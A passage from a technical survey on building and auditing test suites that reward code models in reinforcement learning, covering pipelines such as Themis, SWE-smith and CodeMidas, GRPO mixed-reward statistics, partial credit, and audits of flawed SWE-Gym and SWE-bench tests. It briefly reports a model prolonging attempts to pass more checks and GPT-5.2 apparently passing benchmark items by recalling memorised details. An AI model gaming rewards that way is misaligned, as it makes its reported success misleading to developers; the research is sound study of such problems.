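(The paper prints 56.7 instead of 53.9 in the first row, but the three scores behind it average 53.9.) Training with the new tests raised scores by 0.8 to 1.8 points over training with the old ones. For three of the four models, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with the original tests, even though those tests were limited. Replacing the tests in KodCode, a dataset whose solutions and tests were both written by a model, had a similar effect. The last model in the table scored 57.7 after training on a selection of KodCode problems and 58.8 after training on KodCode problems with Themis tests.

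### Where the expected outputs come from

Themis copies its expected outputs from an accepted solution, so a mistake in that solution becomes a mistake in the tests. He et al. reduce this risk by running up to eight human-written solutions per problem. They require two solutions to agree on more than 90% of the inputs and build the tests from the matching outputs. *Klear-CodeTest* runs two accepted solutions and keeps an input only if both give the same result.

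He and colleagues also design the inputs more carefully. When a problem's answers fall into categories, such as "yes" and "no", the model writes a separate generator for each category. This would correct the surplus of −1 answers in the candy puzzle. For another type of input, the model first describes several flawed solutions and then writes generators meant to make them fail.

Random inputs can miss some flaws. In their example, a program finds the distance from every point of a tree to its root by walking each path separately. In a random tree of 100,000 points, the paths are short and the program needs roughly a million additions. If the tree is a single long chain, the program needs about 5 billion and runs out of time. A random generator will almost never produce that chain.

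The extra work on inputs made the tests much better at rejecting incorrect programs. He and colleagues took programs written by a small Qwen model and got the true verdicts from the contest sites. When the tests used only inputs that a model had written directly, 42.4% of the programs that passed were correct, compared with 79.2% when the tests used all the types of input. The share of correct programs that passed barely changed, falling from 92.3% to 91.7%. Generating the tests cost an average of 23 cents per problem in model calls.

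In training, the benefit was again smaller. He and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 5,000 problems and tested it on 105 others, so one percentage point is about one problem. Its pass@1, the share of problems solved on a single attempt, rose from 38.5% to 39.4% with their tests and fell to 37.0% with TACO's. The share solved at least once in ten attempts rose more, from 56.2% to 64.8% with their tests and to 57.1% with TACO's. *Klear-CodeTest* reports a rise from 54.1% to 59.1% for the same model on a larger set of problems, and to 57.3% with TACO's tests.

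All of this depends on accepted solutions, and about a third of the problems that He and colleagues collected had none. *AceCoder* generates tests without them. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite existing programming questions and "imagine" about 20 tests for each, including the expected outputs. Many of these outputs were wrong, so a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote a program for each question, and the pipeline deleted every test that the program failed. It also removed questions with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 87,000 of the original 124,000 questions.

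The stronger model's program is the oracle, although nobody has checked it. If it contains an error, the filter deletes the correct tests that would expose the error and keeps any wrong tests that the program passes. The tests were still good enough to learn from. In 80 training steps, Zeng and colleagues raised the average score of the base Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model, which had no instruction training, from 44.4 to 52.3. The instruction-trained version rose only from 55.2 to 55.9.

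*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single checking program with many. A model rewrites contest problems into harder ones and writes a first set of tests. Eight other models then write eight programs each, 64 in all, and the pipeline runs every program on every test. It shows a few of the programs and their results to the test-writing model, which looks for inputs that would break them. It also gives the model five programs that behave almost identically and asks for tests that some of them pass and others fail. Three rounds of this raised the average number of tests per problem from 11 to 35 and lowered the candidate programs' pass@1 from 43.8% to 31.2%.

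A falling pass rate could mean that the tests now catch more wrong programs, or that more of the tests are wrong. EvolveCoder guards against the second possibility mainly by deleting any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass. With 64 programs, a test needs seven passes to survive, so this rule can keep a wrong expected output that seven programs share and delete a correct one that only six produce. Five of the eight models belong to the same Qwen3 family, so shared mistakes are quite possible. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the tests are correct and point to the training results instead. Qwen3-4B rose from an average of 44.8 to 46.6 with the first set of tests and to 49.0 with the final set. That is decent evidence that the later tests were better on balance, but it gives little indication of how many are wrong.

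*ACE* (2026) goes further and uses adversarial tests that consist only of inputs, with no expected outputs. The pipeline records how the candidate programs behave on each input, and if they all fail, it discards the input as probably invalid. This only partly removes the need for known answers, because *ACE* also uses ordinary tests that have them.

| Pipeline | Source of the expected outputs | What the tests must agree with |
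|---|---|---|
| Themis | Accepted solution | The validator's input rules |
| HARDTESTGEN | Up to eight human solutions | Two solutions that largely agree |
| Klear-CodeTest | Two accepted solutions | Both solutions, on every input |
| AceCoder | A model's guess | One program by a stronger model |
| EvolveCoder | A model's guess | At least 10% of 64 model-written programs |

For problems with no accepted solution, He and colleagues also asked a model for the simplest program that would give the right answer, however slowly. One of their examples is a game with two rows of cards, some blank. The player may turn each blank into any of seven letters and reorder each row, and the program must decide whether the rows can be made to match. The model failed to write a correct fast solution, but its slow one, which tries every combination of letters, worked. Each extra blank multiplies the running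 time by seven, so the pipeline uses this program only on short inputs. It also adds one input of the maximum size, on which a submission only has to finish in time.

On 165 contest problems with 50 programs each, tests made this way accepted 17.7% of the wrong programs, while tests made by AceCoder's method accepted 32.5%. Both rejected between 2% and 3% of the correct programs. AceCoder's method has the model write each test's input and output together, so the model keeps to small cases it can work out. For one problem with a limit of 100,000 items, none of its tests had more than five items, and slow programs passed.

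Better models will help with some of this. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found that every model it evaluated struggled to expose the harder faults and that the best were well behind human experts. He and colleagues, however, saw clear gains from newer models. On a set of harder problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 84.2% when GPT-4o wrote the inputs to 93.2% when Claude 4 Sonnet did. Model-generated outputs remain a problem, because a model's solution is most trustworthy on problems the model can already solve, whereas training needs problems that it often gets wrong. The slow-program method avoids this problem only where a slow solution is much easier to write than a fast one.

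### Breaking a repository that works

For a whole repository, the working code can itself serve as the reference solution. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) adds bugs to a working project. An agent first installs the latest version, and a person spends about seven minutes checking the setup and confirming that more than 80% of the tests pass. The pipeline then generates bugs, runs the project's tests on each buggy version and keeps the bugs that make at least one passing test fail. Those tests become the fail-to-pass tests. A model that is shown the bug and a failing test writes the bug report that the agent being trained will receive.

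SWE-smith therefore reuses existing test suites instead of writing new tests, and gets about 390 tasks per project on average. Yang and colleagues made 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time, although the $1,360 paid for descriptions of only 10,000 of the bugs.

The bugs come from several sources. To compare them, Yang and colleagues made 1,000 tasks from each source and had a strong model attempt them. For each source, they then trained a small model to imitate the same number of successful attempts. The last column gives the small model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks.

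| How the bug arises | Candidates that broke a test | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 5.7% |
| A script alters the code, for example by removing a condition | 40.2% | 8.6% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 8.8% |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 9.2% |

The scores have margins of error of about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the last three are indistinguishable. Asking a model for a bug was the most productive method but gave the least useful training data. When a model rewrites a function and no test breaks, the new function may be correct or may contain a mistake that no test covers, and the pipeline can't distinguish the two cases. Code with poor tests therefore yields few tasks, even if it could contain many bugs.

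Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reinforcement learning, raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from about 7% to 40.2%, a record for open models in April 2025. Artificial bugs may still be less useful for training than real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), the paper behind the Scale-SWE collection, trained one model on SWE-smith tasks and another on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real tasks. The model trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse. That result may be biased, since the paper promotes its own collection of real tasks.

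### Deriving tests from the code itself

*CodeMidas* (September 2026) needs no existing tests, pull requests or documentation. An agent searches a project for a function that outsiders can call and whose effects they can observe. It removes the core of the code behind that function and writes a description of what the missing part should do. The solver gets the description and the remaining code, and may write the missing part in any way that meets the description.

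To make the tests, an agent calls the original code with inputs chosen to cover each requirement and records the results. Copying the results wholesale would make the tests too strict, since the original code does many things that the description doesn't require. If the description requires a bad input to raise a certain type of error, the test checks the type but not the wording of the message. An agent reviews every assertion and replaces any that check for something not in the description, such as a particular order of results.

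The pipeline then removes anything that might give the answer away, including compiled copies of the deleted code and the project's own tests for it. It runs each task in six fresh containers, and the tests must fail in the two without the original code and pass in the four with it. Next, one agent searches the environment for leaks that would let an agent skip the work. Another attempts the task four times, and a reviewer compares its judgement of each attempt with the test results. The pipeline rejects tasks that have confirmed leaks or faulty tests, or that a strong model always or never solves.

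This left 5,545 tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 languages. They are larger than most mined tasks, with a median reference solution of 142 changed lines, compared with 34 in SWE-rebench V2. The group, mostly from the Chinese company Xiaomi, used them to train the company's MiMo-V2.5 model with GRPO. The model's score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of repository repairs, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line work. On ProgramBench, where an agent builds whole programs, the share of tasks on which it passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. The training tasks included none of these benchmarks' problems and mostly involved a different kind of work, so the gains suggest that training with tests derived from code builds skills that carry over to other tasks.

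The group also trained on smaller samples and on about 8,000 tasks that had skipped the cleaning and checking.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Held-out CodeMidas tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 checked | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 checked | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 checked | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| About 8,000 unchecked | 17.1% | 40.2% |

On both measures, 1,000 checked tasks did slightly better than 8,000 unchecked ones. The checks removed leaks, unstable environments, faulty tests and tasks of unsuitable difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the tests. On a third benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the full checked set led the unchecked one by only 0.6 points.

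### Code that has to be right already

Each of these methods takes its expected behaviour from code known or assumed to be correct. For a contest problem, "correct" usually means that the solution passed the site's private tests. If those tests missed a case, a solution that passed may still get it wrong, and a pipeline that relies on that solution will record the wrong answer as correct. Agreement between independent solutions makes this less likely, but it is weaker protection when the solutions come from models with similar training.

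The assumption is less safe for ordinary repositories, where nobody has confirmed that most of the behaviour is correct. Suppose a date library accepts 29 February 1900, although 1900 was not a leap year. An agent that derives tests from this library may record "accepted" as the expected result, and a submission that correctly rejects the date will then fail. A reviewer can catch the mistake by comparing the test with the task description, but the description comes from the same code and may repeat the mistake. It is also not always clear what counts as a mistake. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) observes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, or from a user's.

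The need for correct code also limits what an agent can practise. It can rebuild an existing feature or repair damage to one. A feature that nobody has built yet has no code to run, and a person has to decide what it should do before anyone, human or model, can write a trustworthy test.

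## Tasks on which every attempt earns the same reward

A task can have a clear description and tests that never err, and still teach a model nothing. GRPO only compares rollouts within a group, so if all of them pass or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. (Software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation so that the formula gives zero instead of an undefined 0/0.)

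### How often a group has mixed rewards

Suppose a model passes a task with probability p on each independent attempt. All G rollouts in a group pass with probability p^G, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a useful group, with at least one pass and one failure, is what remains:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Dividing G by this chance gives the average number of rollouts spent for each useful group. For groups of eight:

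| Chance of passing (p) | Groups with mixed rewards | Rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 5% | 33.7% | 24 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 14 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 8 |
| 90% | 57.0% | 14 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 104 |

Larger groups barely help with very hard tasks. When the probability p that a rollout passes is tiny, a group of 16 is about twice as likely to contain a pass as a group of eight, but it also uses twice as many rollouts. With either group size, the model needs about 1/p rollouts on average to get one pass.

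The formula applies to each task separately, so using a collection's average pass rate can overstate the share of mixed groups. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real repository faults. Before training, the model passed 48% of its attempts. If every task had had a 48% pass rate, nearly all groups would have been mixed. In three training runs, only 2,365 of 3,840 groups (61.6%) were mixed. Every attempt failed in 20.7% of groups and passed in 17.7%. The researchers had already left out tasks that the model always solved and cut the share of tasks it never solved from 54% to 15%.

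Pass rates tend to cluster at 0% and 100%. For *SWE-Master* (2026), two strong models attempted each issue in four software collections between 3 and 12 times, and they either always solved or always failed most of the issues. Using so few attempts exaggerates the pattern, since a model with a 20% chance of passing fails three times in a row about half the time. But groups of attempts with both passes and failures were scarce in other training runs too. In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026), only 301 of 1,136 groups provided a training signal.

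### Why long tasks make this expensive

An all-or-nothing reward that an agent rarely earns is called a sparse reward, and longer tasks tend to make rewards sparser. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) analyses the simple case where an agent must get every one of H steps right. If each step succeeds with probability ε, the whole attempt succeeds with probability ε^H. At 95% per step, an agent completes 60% of 10-step tasks, 7.7% of 50-step tasks and 0.6% of 100-step tasks. Over the same three lengths, the share of mixed groups falls from 98% to 47% to 4.6%. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so their success rates should fall less steeply.

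Each attempt at a long task also takes more computing time. Zhang and colleagues' runs took 168 to 401 GPU-hours for 10,240 rollouts of up to 80 tool calls each, or roughly one to two and a half GPU-minutes per rollout. At that rate, getting a useful group takes 8 to 19 GPU-minutes on a task the model passes half the time, and 16 to 39 GPU-hours on one it passes once in a thousand attempts. Larger agents take even more time. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks that could take more than 300 tool calls. One batch of about 500 attempts used hundreds of hours of time in sandboxes, the isolated machines that run an agent's commands.

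Some zero rewards are avoidable. Early in *SWE-Master*'s reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts ran out of time or turns before the agent submitted anything, and earned zero. The team tested the unfinished work and found that 24.3% of these attempts had already fixed the issue. It then began submitting unfinished work automatically, for half the usual reward.

### Discarding uniform groups

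The simplest remedy is to discard groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong and draw replacements. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this after scoring the rollouts, and keeps sampling new tasks until mixed groups fill the batch. In its mathematics training, adding this step raised the score on a 2024 competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of DAPO's five changes to plain GRPO.

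The rarer mixed groups are, the more extra sampling training needs. With 61.6% of groups mixed, filling a batch takes about 1.6 times as many rollouts, and with 35% mixed, almost three times as many. The example settings in NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* use draws of three times as many tasks as an update needs and allow at most ten draws. The DAPO team argues that the extra rollouts add little time, because each step has to wait for the longest answers anyway, and that training needs fewer steps. That argument is weaker for agents, because each attempt occupies a sandbox. *Selective Rollout* (2026) criticizes DAPO for discarding groups only after generating them, and proposes predicting which groups will be uniform so that training can stop them midway.

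Resampling also does not always improve the model. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it required more computation without improving accuracy. However, the paper may not have tested the same procedure as DAPO. It attributes the result to a filter that can remove the correct answers to a question and leave the worse ones, whereas DAPO removes whole groups.

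Developers can also filter tasks before training. *ProgAgent* (2026), which trains agents to combine software tools, had four sizes of a model attempt each task eight times each, for a total of 32 attempts per task. It kept the 215 of 250 tasks with a pass rate above zero and below 80% at every size.

A filter based on eight attempts will also discard some tasks that the model could have learned from. A model with a 5% chance of passing a task fails all eight attempts 66% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for the same bias, because a fixed group size steers training towards tasks of medium difficulty. It gives hard tasks more attempts instead. This keeps some hard tasks in training, but a model with probability p of passing a task still needs about 1/p attempts to find its first success.

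Having more mixed groups doesn't guarantee better training either. Zhang and colleagues replaced the 77 never-solved tasks in their set with tasks that the model sometimes solved. The share of mixed groups rose from 61.6% to 70.8%, but the model's average gain on two held-out benchmarks was 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 without the filter, a difference well within the variation between runs. (Many of the never-solved tasks turned out to have faulty tests, which is a separate problem.)

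### Credit for passing part of the suite

Another remedy is to give partial credit. A program that passes eight of ten tests seems closer to success than one that passes none, and rewarding it more would produce varied rewards in many groups where every attempt fails. However, it is hard to decide how much each test should count.

Take the earlier task of adding up the odd elements in even positions, counting positions from zero. Attempt B ignores oddness. Suppose another attempt, C, checks for oddness but has a common bug and never reads the last element. The suite has ten tests:

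- Five use lists of five odd numbers. B passes these and C fails them.
- Three use lists of four odd numbers. Both programs pass.
- Two use lists of four numbers with even numbers in even positions. B fails these and C passes them.

If six of the eight rollouts produce B and two produce C, the whole group fails and the model learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. Rewarding the share of tests passed gives B 0.8 and C 0.5, which the GRPO formula turns into advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. The weights now change, but the model becomes more likely to ignore oddness, because most of the tests are easy ones that don't check for it.

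*VeRPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weights the tests to avoid this. Each test starts with a weight of exp(−2ρ), where ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass it, so rarely passed tests count for more. The method then divides each weight by a measure of how many other tests have similar pass rates, so that many easy tests can't outweigh a few hard ones. A program's partial credit is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes.

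| Program | Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Share passed | VeRPO partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (six rollouts) | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.8 | about 0.3 |
| C (two rollouts) | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.5 | about 0.7 |
| A correct program, for comparison | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1.0 | about 0.9 |

VeRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so C's advantage is about +0.3 and B's is about −0.1. It then adds a second advantage based on whether the whole suite passed, which keeps complete solutions ahead of partial ones.

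The weights measure how rare a success is within the group, which isn't the same as progress. If the two C programs had instead returned 0 for every list, and 0 was the right answer to both hard tests, these useless programs would get about 0.6 and B about 0.2. The second advantage can't correct this, because it is zero for every program in an all-failed group.

Wang and colleagues tested VeRPO by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,400 contest problems, with up to four tries at each. Under all-or-nothing GRPO, 60% to 70% of groups gave no training signal, compared with less than 25% under VeRPO. The weighting added only a tenth of a second to each training step. The score on Codeforces problems rose from 31.6% with GRPO to 40.4% with VeRPO. Partial credit accounted for only part of that gain, since a version with VeRPO's other changes but no partial credit scored 34.7%. Rewarding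 the raw share of tests passed, without the second advantage, averaged 51.5% over five benchmarks, the same as GRPO, while the full method averaged 55.0%.

T1's training used a simpler rule, the number of checks passed divided by 20. The team chose the number over the fraction because it had designed harder tasks to have more checks. The median task has four checks, so a complete solution earns 0.2, while a failed attempt that passes 10 of 20 checks on another task earns 0.5. This imbalance matters less than it would if rewards were compared directly, because T1 makes one attempt per task and uses PPO, whose second network can learn to predict different rewards for different tasks.

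A run with all-or-nothing rewards reached 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and two runs that rewarded the number of checks passed reached 59.9% and 64.0%. Those two runs also used different tasks and started from a better model, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone. In experiments with a smaller model, rewarding the number of checks passed also led the agent to prolong its attempts so it could pass more checks.

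### Building tasks near the model's limit

Developers can also make new tasks of the right difficulty. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Combinatorial Synthesis* that most synthetic problems are too easy because models write them by lightly rewording existing ones. Their method first breaks contest problems into elements such as the type of data and the main operation. A language model then combines one central element with others and writes a new problem from the combination, along with a reference solution and a program that generates tests. The method keeps the problem if the solution passes the tests. It then generates slightly wrong solutions and revises the tests to catch more of them.

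In one original problem, the program must count the total mismatches between a short binary string and every stretch of the same length in a longer one. Ordinary rewriting kept the binary strings and the mismatch count. The new method produced a problem that needs a different algorithm, in which a machine inspects fabric and the program must find the largest defect score in each stretch of a roll.

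Zheng and colleagues used 1,710 contest problems to make 5,000 new ones. Three small Qwen models solved about 28% of the new problems on average, compared with 82% of the problems in KodCode. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model separately on equal numbers of problems from each source. Its average score on two sets of recent contest problems rose from 18.2% to 25.8% with the new problems and to 23.2% with KodCode. On one of those sets, which has only 167 problems, training on problems made this way raised the number solved at least once in eight attempts by eight (4.8 points), while training on real contest problems raised it by one (0.6 points).

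Zheng and colleagues also checked how often the model's reference solutions were wrong, using 300 existing problems with trusted tests. Their pipeline accepted the model's solution to 160 of them, and 90.6% of those solutions passed the trusted tests, so about one in 11 was wrong. A wrong reference solution can make a problem look harder than it is. The experiments covered only small models writing single programs, so they don't show how well the method would work for agents.

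A pipeline can make tasks for agents harder in steps. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly extended the reference solutions of command-line tasks and updated the tests and instructions to match. Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks at about five cents each. The share that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved within four attempts fell from 90% in the first round to 2.5% in the last. Partial credit can only partly help with the hardest tasks, because failed attempts also passed a smaller share of the checks. The proportion of failures that passed at least three-quarters of the checks fell from 86.4% in the first round to 1.2% in the last.

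### A supply that depends on the model

The right task difficulty changes as the model improves during training. The DAPO team found that the share of questions its model answered correctly every time kept rising. If a model's chance of passing a task goes from 50% to 99%, the number of rollouts needed to get a group with differing rewards rises from 8 to 104 on average. Zhang and colleagues kept 1,087 SWE-Gym tasks after checking the tests, and their small model solved 379 of them on all eight attempts before training began. When Reflection prepared the data for *Beam*, it removed software tasks that a reference model solved reliably.

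As a model improves, it also solves some harder tasks more often. A task whose chance of success rises from 1% to 10% needs 14 rollouts per useful group instead of 104. But a fixed collection has a limited number of such tasks, so a collection that gives a small research model plenty of useful tasks can have almost none left for a leading model.

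## Tests that reject correct solutions

The read_json function in the data-analysis library pandas accepted data either from a file or as text passed directly in the call. An issue proposed deprecating the second option, which means keeping it for now but warning users that it will be removed. The issue didn't specify the warning's wording. The developers wrote a 27-word warning and a test that passes only if the program gives that warning verbatim. Their pull request later became a training task in SWE-Gym, where an agent that reads only the issue has to produce the developers' exact wording to earn a reward.

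This test is reasonable for pandas because it catches later changes that accidentally alter the warning. Used as a reward, however, it is likely to reject correct patches, because passing depends on information the agent never had. The usual before-and-after check does not detect this problem.

Zhang and colleagues found other versions of this fault in SWE-Gym. In a task from the data tool dvc, the test depends on a private method and a private flag whose names appear nowhere in the issue. In a task from moto, which imitates Amazon's cloud services, the issue is a request for one function to return its results in pages, but the test fails unless a second function does too.

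### Checking a test with a second fix

To find such tests, Zhang and colleagues audited the assertions in SWE-Gym, which are the individual checks inside each test. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separately read every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests, alongside the issue, the reference solution and the relevant code, and flagged any assertion that might reject a correct fix. Neither was shown how often a model had solved the task. Requiring a detail that an agent could work out from the repository, such as a naming convention, did not count as an error.

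A flag marked only a suspected problem, so the two models, now working as coding agents, each wrote a witness for every flagged assertion. A witness is a patch that follows the issue but differs from the reference solution in the disputed detail. In the pandas task, both witnesses worded the warning differently. Each agent then ran the tests on its own witness. The task received a false-negative verdict if the flagged assertion rejected a witness that the model that wrote it considered a reasonable reading of the issue. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, each model reviewed the other's witness and the two debated. These debates cleared 171 tasks.

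Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects a correct fix. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one model upheld the other 128. About half of the 1,091 verdicts involved behaviour that the issue did not ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth, and some verdicts had several causes.

Running the tests proves that they reject the witness, but deciding whether the witness is correct still requires a judgement about the issue. Two models gave conflicting assessments of a task from the medical-imaging library MONAI, in which a function adds an unwanted dimension to certain arrays. The issue reports the fault for arrays but illustrates the cause with a plain integer, and the test also checks an integer. In one model's assessment, the integer check demanded more than the issue did, while in the other's,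 any real fix would cover the integer case.

Two members of the group checked a sample by hand without seeing the verdicts. Both agreed that 33 of 45 flagged assertions required something that neither the issue nor the repository settles. Scaling the 55% by that ratio gives about 40%, though the sample was small and left out tasks that the model always solves. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) provides an independent count. Two annotators labelled all 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks and found that in 44.3% the pull request did not match its issue. In 15.9%, the tests required an exact value, such as an error message, that the issue never gave. Their definition of a mismatch is broader in one respect, because it includes pull requests that were buggy or only completed earlier work. The estimates of 55%, 40% and 44.3% are close enough to conclude that the problem affects a large share of the collection.

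### Tasks that no reasonable attempt can pass

Flawed tests were more common among the tasks that Zhang and colleagues' small Qwen model had never solved in eight attempts. In the model's 512-task training set, 74% of the 77 never-solved tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the 435 tasks it had sometimes solved. The annotators' labels from *PAIChecker* show a similar contrast in the larger pool behind the sample, 61% against 21%, so the difference doesn't depend on the two auditing models.

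A zero pass rate is therefore poor evidence that a task is hard. A training method that gives unsolved tasks extra attempts will spend much of the extra computing time on tasks whose tests no reasonable patch can pass.

The Qwen team reached a similar conclusion in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) with a less detailed check. Its judge is an agent that explores a task's environment, reads the tests and decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The team gave the judge worked examples and the reference patch and tested it on tasks that people had labelled. It was right every time it judged an instruction clear, but wrong about a quarter of the time when it judged that the tests matched the instruction. On SWE-rebench, the judge rated a much larger fraction of tasks as low-quality among those an internal Qwen model never solved than among those it usually solved.

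Careful human screening has not eliminated the problem either. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it warned that the original SWE-bench tests were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. The new version was meant to exclude such tasks. According to *UTBoost* (2025), 93 professional developers screened 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one, and 500 were kept. Epoch AI later described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low.

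In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a new audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that enforce one implementation (35.5%) or check functionality that the description omits (18.8%). In one problem, the tests import a helper function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem without that function fails at the import, before any check runs.

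OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the problems it did not audit. Wang and colleagues examined all 500 and found mismatches in 13.6%. The share was 41.2% among the 34 problems that none of 131 agents on the public leaderboard had solved, and 5.7% among those that more than 100 agents had solved.

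### The errors that reach the weights

A test that rejects everything mostly wastes computing time, because a group of failures leaves the weights unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' three GRPO runs on the 512 original tasks, the never-solved tasks with flawed tests took up 11.1% of the groups but supplied only 0.9% of those with mixed rewards. The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5%. (Counting only verdicts that both auditing models upheld, the figure is 12.2%.)

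In one group of eight rollouts on the pandas task, every patch added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' wording and passed, and four of the others failed only the test that checks for that wording. The update therefore favoured the developers' phrasing over equally useful warnings. Across six groups on this task, 15 rollouts failed only this test, and 11 of them passed once the researchers removed the check on the wording.

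A model can match such wording by remembering it. OpenAI saw signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description did not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. Rewarding a model for solving such a task may partly reward it for having seen the project before.

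Dropping every task that the model never solves would remove 40% of the flawed tasks from the training set, but only 4% of the mixed groups that flawed tasks produce. DAPO's rule of discarding groups with uniform rewards has the same weakness, because it keeps any group with mixed rewards, whatever the cause. Zhang and colleagues' filtered set contained no never-solved tasks, yet flawed tasks still produced 19.9% of its mixed groups.

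The researchers disabled the flagged assertions and reran the tests on zero-reward rollouts to see how many good patches these tests were rejecting. They could disable every flagged assertion in 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks, and 30% of the zero-reward rollouts on those tasks then passed. More than half of the mixed groups contained at least one of these newly passing rollouts.

### Training on audited tasks

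Zhang and colleagues next tested whether better tests produce a better model. They released the 1,087 tasks they kept after the audit, including 184 with repaired descriptions, as SWE-Gym-Verified. From these they drew 512 tasks with nearly the same mix of difficulty as the original set, so the model's initial pass rate was 49.8% on the audited set and 48.3% on the original one. The two sets share 314 tasks. The group trained the Qwen model three times on each set, with different random seeds, and scored it on tasks from repositories outside the training data.

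| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

Runs trained on the audited tasks scored an average of 2.4 points higher than runs trained on the original tasks on the first benchmark, and 2.7 points higher on the second. With only three runs per set, these differences could be due to chance. Each is a little less than twice its standard error (a measure of how far chance variation between runs could shift the result), and on each benchmark some runs on the original tasks scored as well as some runs on the audited ones. When the two benchmarks are averaged, however, every run on audited tasks gained more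 than every run on original tasks, and the difference is almost three times its standard error. The evidence for a benefit is fairly good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The group used 100 separate tasks to choose which version of each model to score. On these tasks, the two models' results were close for the first 40 steps but diverged late in training. The model trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the one trained on audited tasks ended at 53.0%. The difference might not have shown up in a short trial run.

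Having more mixed groups doesn't explain the gain, because the filtered set had the most mixed groups and gained the least. The audited set also had fewer groups in which a test penalized correct patches, and its never-solved tasks were ones the model could learn to solve. Those tasks earned a reward on 7.6% of rollouts during training, compared with 0.8% for the never-solved tasks with flawed tests. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

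The Qwen team also trained with and without its quality filter. Training on the filtered data gave better results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. Low-quality tasks are more common among the unsolved ones, so the filter probably changed the training set's difficulty as well as its quality.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger pool of 17,861 tasks from three collections, all of which had passed the before-and-after check. An agent wrote correct patches that differed from the reference, as in the SWE-Gym audit, and plausible but wrong ones. It then ran the real tests on both kinds. It rejected 17.6% of the tasks because their tests were too restrictive and 30.0% because they were too loose. It kept 7,500 tasks and rewrote the descriptions of 1,233 of them.

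The 17.6% is not directly comparable with SWE-Gym's 55%, because Liu and colleagues counted tasks with rewritten descriptions separately and took half of their pool from Scale-SWE, where a model had written each description from the tests. Restrictive tests and rewritten descriptions together made up 32% of the tasks from SWE-rebench V2, which uses the developers' own issues.

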